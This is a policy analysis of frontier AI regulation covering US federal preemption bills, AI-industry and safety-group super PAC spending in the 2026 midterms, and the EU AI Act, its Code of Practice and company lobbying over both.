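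Warner's proposal is closest to the voluntary federal reviews that Trump set up in June 2026. It would have a government institute test models directly, while the FRONTIER Act would license private organisations to judge them. Government testers do not depend on developers for fees, but the institute would need enough money and expert staff to keep pace with the companies.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November and will pursue a similar agenda there. He supports federal safety standards with independent verification, fines for violations and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would restore at the federal level some of what he had to remove from his California bills.

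### What companies and trade groups want

OpenAI asked for preemption before any state had passed a frontier AI law. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI action plan, it suggested that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. Google asked the White House that month to support preemption of state laws on frontier models. OpenAI later supported similar laws in California, New York and Illinois, which is compatible with its earlier position because the company presents those laws as a route to a national standard.

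Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times in June 2025 that AI was changing too fast for Congress to block state action for a decade without a national plan. He wanted a federal transparency standard and accepted that it could then supersede state laws. Anthropic therefore disagreed with the moratorium's supporters about what Congress should do before displacing state laws, but in 2025, at least, it did not insist that states stay free to set stricter rules than the federal standard.

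Andreessen Horowitz has proposed that Congress govern how companies develop models and that states punish harmful uses. The firm invests in many young companies, and its proposal would prevent a state from setting rules for model development that later spread to start-ups. It would also benefit the firm's larger investments, including OpenAI and xAI. xAI's clearest action against state regulation was its lawsuit in Colorado, but that concerned a law on discrimination, so it is weak evidence of the company's view of frontier rules. Meta and Google belong to CCIA, whose campaign is easier to follow than most of its members' own campaigns.

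In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion (94%) would be extra tax revenue. The estimate assumes that state laws slow AI adoption, that preemption would speed it up, and that faster adoption would raise productivity and therefore taxable income. Broadband Breakfast notes that the adoption and productivity figures are CCIA's own assumptions.

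Even if those assumptions were right, the estimate would not show the value of the FRONTIER Act. Most of the state AI laws passed in 2025 have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and section 9(b) would leave most of them in force. If Congress changed the deadline by which OpenAI must report a safety incident, that would be unlikely to affect whether a business uses AI for its accounts.

Schruers made a more careful argument in December, saying that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. As an example of conflicting duties, he cited laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so. The example is fair, but the FRONTIER Act would not resolve that conflict, because it explicitly lets states pass laws on age verification and the protection of minors.

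On audits, Schruers wanted lawmakers to decide first what an auditor should measure, and suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act on July 28, though this does not prove that it opposed the bill. Its reaction to Trahan's floor will be more informative, because a floor would give CCIA's members new federal duties and leave in place most of the patchwork of state laws they complain about.

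Federal lobbying disclosures cannot easily fill the gaps in these public positions. Like California's, they do not break down a company's lobbying spending by bill, and they do not show which side it took on each one.

Some company leaders have also asked Washington for more than a uniform rule. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. No state could organise such an effort, so leaders who prefer Washington for this purpose are not necessarily looking for the mildest regulator.

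### The prospects for a federal law

Public opinion makes a bare ban on state laws harder to pass than it was in 2025. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

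In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, podcast host Rob Wiblin writes that people in Washington consider preemption "basically off the table" in the remaining weeks of this Congress. He expects it to be difficult in the next Congress too, and considers a court challenge the greater threat to California's rules. Wiblin supports those rules and his account of opinion in Washington is hearsay, but it fits the election results and the views of the December panel. Fiefia doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time, and Schruers expected some federal action but was unsure how far it would go.

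From January, Democrats in either house can block a federal law that bars stricter state rules, and Trump can veto one that sets minimum standards and lets states go further. Developers that want relief from state law will have to offer Democrats stronger federal duties in exchange and persuade Trump to accept more regulation than his framework proposed. Until they do both, California can keep tightening its rules.

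## Election spending by AI companies and their critics

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 may decide whether federal law overrides state AI laws. Investors, AI company leaders and safety advocates spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, mostly through two rival networks of super PACs. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation under a single set of national rules. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws.

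### How the money moves

A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor can be another committee or a nonprofit. Leading the Future's main super PAC passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. A Democratic voter therefore sees advertisements from a group that supports only Democrats, although the same donors pay for Republican campaigns elsewhere. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements about issues and does not have to name its donors.

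Four people supplied nearly all of the $75.1 million that the main super PAC reported. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker by the writer Molly White, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave their own money, so the gift is weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than the company's testimony in Illinois. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the network put its total at more than $140 million. The difference may be unpaid pledges and gifts to the nonprofit.

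Public First also has a super PAC for each party, but most of its election money passes through its nonprofit, Public First Action. By the end of September, its Democratic super PAC had received $20.7 million, including $15.4 million directly from the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. The public can see the nonprofit's payments but not who funded them.

Anthropic has disclosed giving $20 million to Public First Action. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the group may use the money to educate the public about AI policy but not for elections. This restriction probably has a limited effect, because Anthropic's money can pay for the educational work and free other donations for candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the nonprofit's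 $80 million to Anthropic, which would imply a second $20 million gift. Citation Needed's *Public First* also reports donations to the super PACs of $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about $2.2 million from other employees.

Leading the Future names more of its donors, but its payments are harder to follow. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had each sent virtually all their money to a single new company (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*). This would hide which businesses made the advertisements and did the other work.

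The networks' aims are more alike than their campaigns against each other suggest. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, told CNBC he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and that the group was not against state laws. It supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, said preempting state law would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive federal rules. The networks disagree mainly about how much Congress should require of developers before it displaces state law.

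### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, where Vlasto had been a spokesperson. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. The crypto industry supplied nearly half of all corporate election money in 2024, according to a count by the watchdog Public Citizen cited in Marketplace's *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (2025). CNBC puts Fairshake's spending that year at $200 million.

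Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Fairshake's money may have helped, but Republicans friendly to the industry also won the White House and both houses of Congress in 2024, so the law does not prove that such spending works.

The method may also work better for crypto than for AI. Only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that anger about AI was already spreading in both parties by late 2025. If Peltzman is right that politicians grant an industry fewer favours when voters are paying attention, the same sum should buy fewer favours for AI companies.

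### State committees and a newer opponent

Meta set up its own committees, partly to counter AI regulation in the states. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an independent tracker, lists $45 million for its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a California committee. Both were dormant in late June. Meta's committees for Texas and Illinois races were active, but the company had spent only $1.9 million. Counts of federal election spending exclude money spent on state races.

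In Florida's race for governor, both networks supported the Republican Byron Donalds. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him. Public First ran its own, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Donalds won after backing state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed.

Two Democratic operatives founded another super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. Its backers include union members and AI safety researchers. It spent more than $1 million against two candidates who lost: Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana whom American Mission supported.

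### Why the totals differ

The published totals cover different groups, dates and kinds of spending. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit, uses Public First's own figure for its midterm spending. CNBC's count, relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, covers AI groups' spending on federal candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, covers the two main networks' spending in the primaries. The trackers count independent expenditures, which are spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with a campaign. For Public First, the table adds the Democratic committee's total to the Republican committee's total, which comes from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*.

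| Count | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, via NDTV Profit | Over $63 million for Public First; at least $54 million for Leading the Future | Spending on the midterms |
| CNBC, via UA.News | About $78.5 million | AI groups' spending on federal candidates, from filings to October 20 |
| The Intercept, by Sledge | $50.7 million | The two networks' spending on primaries |
| Citation Needed | $37.3 million for Leading the Future | Independent expenditures on federal candidates, to late November |
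| Transformer | $26.4 million for Public First | Independent expenditures on federal candidates, to December 1 |

Public First's own spending figure is more than twice what the filings show for federal candidates. The nonprofit's issue advertisements, state races and running costs could explain much of the gap, as could a $3 million transfer to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, but outsiders cannot check the full amount.

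The Intercept's primary total is consistent with the trackers' figures. Subtracting the $27.4 million that TechCrunch reported for Leading the Future leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. CNBC's primary figure for groups that want stronger safeguards is higher, at $32.1 million, probably because it includes groups outside the Public First network. UA.News's breakdown of CNBC's total adds up to only $73 million, which is $5.5 million short. The gap is not in primary spending, since the primary amounts match the 74% share that CNBC reports.

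The filings are not yet complete. The trackers' figures for independent expenditures run to late November or December 1, but Transformer's figures for donations to the committees stop at the end of September or in mid-October. The donation figures may therefore omit donors who paid for the last weeks of the campaign.

### The New York primary

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He was far from the front of a crowded field in November 2025, when Leading the Future made him its first target. CNBC reports that the group opposed him largely because he had sought a stricter version of the act than the one that became law. Weigel thought the attack helped Bores by giving him an opponent to run against.

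Think Big spent about $8.2 million opposing him. Public First's Democratic committee spent $13.2 million supporting him by Citation Needed's count, or about $15 million according to Bloomberg and CNBC. He lost to Micah Lasher in June, 39% to 35%.

The result is poor evidence that the industry can buy an election, because the side that spent more lost. The margin was small enough that the $8.2 million spent attacking Bores could have changed the outcome, but nobody knows how he would have done without the publicity the attacks brought him. Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally either, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

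Leading the Future lost some of its donors because of the race. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor it had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. He then started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Public First gained money, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending, Axios reported a week after the primary in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

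### The South Carolina Senate race

Both networks spent much less on the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future made one large exception in South Carolina, where two of its committees spent at least $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, nearly half of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election.

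Building the Future, a new committee that supports candidates who favour data centres, paid for about half of the campaign for Graham. The committee had reported no income by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*, and began advertising in mid-October.

Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Data centres may have hurt Graham, but other Republicans also lost seats that had looked safe, so it is impossible to tell from this race how much the issue or the industry's support contributed to her defeat.

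### What the win rates measure

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 (85%) had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still uncalled. Public First supported 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. These rates mostly reflect which candidates each network chose.

Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. A group could match its win record this way even if its money had no effect on any vote. For example, a group that supported 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and eight in difficult races, each with a 25% chance, should expect about 41 winners (38.8 from the safe seats and two from the difficult races).

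A candidate's party also mattered. In PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?*, a scorecard based on FEC filings, the Senate Republicans' main super PAC had 3% of its general election money on the winning side, while its Democratic counterpart had 100%. It was a very good year for Democrats, so this gap is not evidence that their super PAC chose its advertising better. Public First's rate suffered because it supported several Republicans that year.

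Counting races also gives a $50,000 advertisement the same weight as a $5 million campaign. Crypto and AI super PACs achieved their aim in 80 of 88 primaries, or 91%, but spent only 72% of their money on the winning side, according to White's *Election results*.

Even when the money does win an election, the result may reveal little about voters' views on AI. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that American Mission's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly. Such an advertisement may still make the candidate grateful to the donors.

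### Does the money deter legislators?

Critics say the networks can influence Congress without winning many close races. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argued that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If she is right, the $8.2 million spent against Bores was partly a warning to other legislators, and the network's unspent money, just over $20 million at the end of the campaign, can also influence them.

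Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, believes members of Congress now fear voters on AI more than they fear industry spending. Politicians kept working on AI after Bores lost. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later, and in November House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, Lau and colleagues report. But the FRONTIER Act also offers the industry preemption, so its sponsors did not have to defy the industry much.

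Deterrence is hard to observe because bills that legislators are too afraid to introduce leave no public record. Comparing votes with donations would not reveal it either, since the networks choose candidates who already agree with them. Researchers could instead study legislators who had sponsored AI bills before Leading the Future launched in August 2025. They could check whether those who then faced a realistic primary threat weakened or dropped their bills more often than similar colleagues who did not. Interviews with staff might reveal bills that members abandoned.

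A vote on Trahan's federal floor would further test the claim that money buys influence. Leading the Future spent about $1.1 million on Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who nonetheless called for "federal guardrails", and nearly $600,000 on Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who stressed innovation and competitiveness. The claim would be stronger if Democrats the group supported voted against the floor more often than their earlier statements would predict.

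### The exit polls and the new majorities

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That question combined the two subjects, so the result does not show how many people voted on frontier safety and how many on a data centre near their homes. In a CNBC survey with a more direct question, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32% did not.

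The industry's largest donors mostly backed the party that lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans. These donors now face Democratic majorities in both houses, with several new members who campaigned against the industry. Those members will include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a supporter of state AI laws in Colorado, both of whom had Public First's help.

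Democrats will still need votes from at least four of the 44 Senate Republicans to reach 60. In September Leading the Future announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in states including Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota. Those who won will be among the 44.

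## The European Union: what it requires and how companies shaped it

A developer that sells a frontier model in Europe already has duties under the EU's AI Act, whatever the new Congress does. The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act states the frontier duties in a few sentences and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote while developers commented on the drafts. Companies therefore lobbied first over the Act and then over the Code.

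### When the duties begin

Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold of 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Suppose a company schedules an 80-day training run of 4 × 10^25 operations. The run will cross the threshold on day 20, but the two weeks start when the company approves the schedule, because it already knows then that the run will cross. Developers will therefore often have to notify the Commission before training starts.

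The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, and the Commission can reject the argument. A panel of scientific advisers can also alert the Commission to smaller models that may deserve designation. The European Commission wrote in its 2024 paper on these models that the category might change as society adapts to more advanced AI. Officials could therefore stop treating a model as a systemic risk because people had learned to cope with it, even if the model had not changed.

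### What developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

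The Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. A model that gave bad medical advice to millions of people might count in Europe, though not in California. *Article 55* also covers risks that arise during a model's development, so a developer cannot wait until release to look for them.

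The Act itself is vague about how much of this is enough. For example, it requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The duties began on August 2, 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

### What the Commission can do

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand information, require access to a model to run its own evaluations, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists these powers.

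The Commission can order a developer to reduce risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The AI Office, the unit of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before it requests any measure.

The office has said that it prefers talking with developers to using its formal powers. It had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025, and announced that it would continue or intensify these after August and use its formal powers where the dialogues fell short. This is a reasonable way to supervise a handful of companies whose methods change every few months. But it also means most of the supervision happens in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it led a developer to improve its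 safety work.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few whose models have systemic risk.

The safety chapter sets out procedures for meeting the Act's briefly worded requirements. A company that signs it must write a safety and security framework, as California also requires, and send the AI Office a report on each new model before releasing it in Europe. The company must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or the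 company cannot find anyone qualified.

The chapter also sets the reporting deadlines that the Act omits. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's parameters, ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

Signing is voluntary. Until European standards bodies publish a formal standard, a signatory may rely on the Code to show that it meets the Act's duties. But a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that the Code does not create a presumption that the signatory complies, so the European Commission could still find that a company that followed the Code had broken the law. The practical benefit of signing is that the company knows in advance what the AI Office will look for. A company that does not sign has the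 same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories by September 2026. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the European developers Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The list had about 26 companies when it opened in August 2025.

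xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also noticed that no Chinese company had signed. xAI must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI (Euronews, 2025). Google signed but publicly complained about departures from EU copyright law and steps that slow approvals, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

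These choices suggest that some developers objected more to the copyright rules than to the safety rules. xAI accepted the chapter with the costliest procedures and rejected the one on copyright. A participant from an AI governance non-profit said that during the drafting, industry resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

### OpenAI's early requests

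American technology companies had lobbied over the AI Act for years before ChatGPT. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes direct pressure, industry-funded experts and a late intervention by the US government. The main dispute was over general-purpose systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Some lawmakers wanted to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk too, because customers could use them for any of those purposes.

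OpenAI argued against this in a paper it sent to European officials in September 2022, which Time magazine published in June 2023. The company wrote that GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would leave Europe if it could not, a threat he withdrew within days.

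The following month the European Parliament adopted a position that created separate, lighter duties for "foundation models", an earlier name for general-purpose models, rather than classing all general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI told Time that it supported the new category. The position matched OpenAI's request fairly closely, but Microsoft and Google had asked for much the same thing, so the result cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

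### The attempt to replace the duties with self-regulation

In November 2023, with the Act almost finished, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding duties on foundation models. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have published a description of each model's capabilities and limits, and would at first have faced no penalties for breaking a code. The three governments wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models.

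Two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had made the same argument. Mistral was less than a year old, and its advisers included Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Aleph Alpha was the best-known German developer of language models. Both companies wanted Europe to have its own competitors to OpenAI, as did the French and German governments.

Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the governments' position to pressure from large American companies and "their own industry". The campaign group generally aims to show the power of American companies, so its inclusion of European industry is significant. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), it also warned that even after a deal, much would depend on later decisions by the Commission and standards bodies, where companies could lobby again.

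The negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour session. Developers of the most capable models would have binding duties, and codes of practice would set out how to meet them. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks this compromise severely weakened the law. The compromise did leave a lot to be decided later, but the three governments also failed to get their main demand. They had proposed in their paper that a developer that ignored a code would initially face no penalty, whereas under the Act it can be fined 3% of its turnover and lose access to the European market.

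### Drafting the Code with companies present

The experts began work on the Code in September 2024. About 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, describes how differently the office treated them.

Model developers attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the developers on the list, which also included Mistral and the Finnish company SiloAI. Other participants joined large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the office usually considered the top ten. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when organisers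 told them only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but the developers had the more useful meetings. Only developers know in detail how they test their models, which is a fair reason to hold such meetings but does not explain why, according to several participants, nobody circulated the minutes.

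Readers can use the drafts to check whether companies got what they asked for. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. A third paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, criticises the second draft and names no author. However, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in Germany's public lobbying register, lists the paper among documents from Google's German subsidiary.

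| Second draft, December 2024 | Company request | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination is a systemic risk that developers must assess | Google and Microsoft, in identical words: make it optional | Third draft, March 2025: optional |
| Developers check the copyright status of datasets from third parties | Google: require only "reasonable efforts" | Third draft: "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
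| Outsiders must assess the model's risks | Google: do not make third-party assessment mandatory | Final Code: outside evaluation still required, with exceptions |

The copyright change is the closest match, because the third draft contains the exact phrase Google proposed. The identical wording on discrimination shows that Google and Microsoft, though competitors, coordinated. Neither match proves that a company caused the change. "Reasonable efforts" is a common legal phrase, and the trade association BusinessEurope and others were also pressing for weaker copyright rules. The drafters had their own reason for the discrimination change. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* explains that the drafters thought a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, so the companies that build products with it should answer for human rights violations.

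Google and Microsoft kept only part of what they had won. The final Code left discrimination off the list of risks that developers must always examine, but it required them to list other possible systemic risks themselves, using factors it sets out. A developer that found its model made large-scale discrimination likely could therefore still have to assess that risk.

Both sides agree on the direction of the changes. Members of the European Parliament wrote in March 2025 that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). In *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German technology trade association Bitkom welcomed the final Code as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the Act. The privacy association IAPP reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge,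 presented the companies' involvement as an advantage and called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders".

Companies had influence partly because they could refuse to sign the voluntary code. A code with no signatories would have embarrassed the Commission, and Meta's chief lobbyist had said early in 2025 that Meta would not sign without significant changes. One participant from civil society thought the drafters wanted to give companies just "enough to get them to sign". This leverage was limited because the Act let the Commission impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. Meta ultimately refused to sign, but most of its competitors signed.

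The consultants who helped the AI Office run the process also drew criticism. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The lead consultancy, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read but not over the text itself. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

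### Pressure from the US government

The American government openly supported the companies once Trump returned to office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI, and Trump threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. In it, the Mission also asked the Commission to pause implementing the Act.

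The letter cannot have caused the changes in the third draft, which had already come out in March. The threats in February might have contributed to them, but Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, were already promising lighter regulation to make Europe more competitive. In July the Commission published the Code and refused to postpone the frontier duties, which began in August as planned. American pressure may have affected how the Commission has used its powers since then, but such an effect is much harder to observe than a missed deadline.

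An American company that lobbies in Brussels can therefore also enlist the US government, which can threaten the EU with tariffs. Against California, the White House can sue or withhold grants but has no tariffs to threaten. European politicians who resent the pressure, however, may become less willing to make concessions to the companies.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission later agreed to delay part of the AI Act, though not the rules for frontier models. In November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The package's AI provisions became law as Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect on July 27, 2026, days before many of the rules they postponed would have applied.

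The regulation delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies with generative AI systems already on the market received four extra months, until December 2026, to mark AI-generated content. The regulation also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

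It did not change the 10^25 presumption, the four duties in Article 55, or the Commission's power to evaluate frontier models and fine their developers. The one amendment that directly concerns the Code removed the Commission's power to approve it through a formal legal act. The Commission must still publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate, so signatories can continue to rely on the Code.

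The Omnibus made European supervision stricter for some frontier developers. The AI Office, which used to share the task with national authorities, is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If the company refuses to cooperate, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day, which is about $2.7 million a day for a company with annual turnover of $20 billion. These powers over the finished product add to the office's older powers over the model inside it.

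A wide range of businesses had asked for the delay. In July 2025 executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals with the positions of large technology companies and finds their influence throughout. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) also blames powerful corporations.

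The Commission attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards that companies needed to comply. The standards were late, which helps explain why the delay applied to the high-risk rules, since frontier developers already had the Code. Many of the biggest beneficiaries were ordinary European businesses that make machines or use AI to choose between job applicants. The regulation also moved industrial machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the rules for machines, which does little for chatbot developers. Large technology companies gained from the Omnibus too, but they got almost nothing on frontier models.

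### Spending and meetings

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million lobbying the EU in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies. The total covers lobbying on every EU technology law, including those on competition, privacy and online platforms, so the amount spent on frontier AI is unknown. It also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, three of the companies with the most at stake in the Code. Organisations report their own spending to the EU's register and have some room to judge what counts as lobbying.

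Meeting records give a rough picture of access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The count puts large American platforms and small European manufacturers in the same industry category. It also does not show what anyone said, and it excludes meetings with junior officials, who write much of the text.

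Companies had far more money and meetings than their critics, and they won changes to the Code, but in 2026 they could not get the Commission to reopen the articles on frontier models. This may be because most developers had already signed the Code and started to comply with it, so they had little reason to use political favours to remove duties they were already paying to meet.

### Did European entrants lobby differently?

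European start-ups asked for much the same things as the American incumbents. In 2023, Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted the law to regulate uses instead of models, as OpenAI had the year before. During the drafting of the Code, Mistral attended the same workshops as Google and Meta. In July 2025 it joined the call for a two-year pause and then signed the full Code, which Meta refused to sign.

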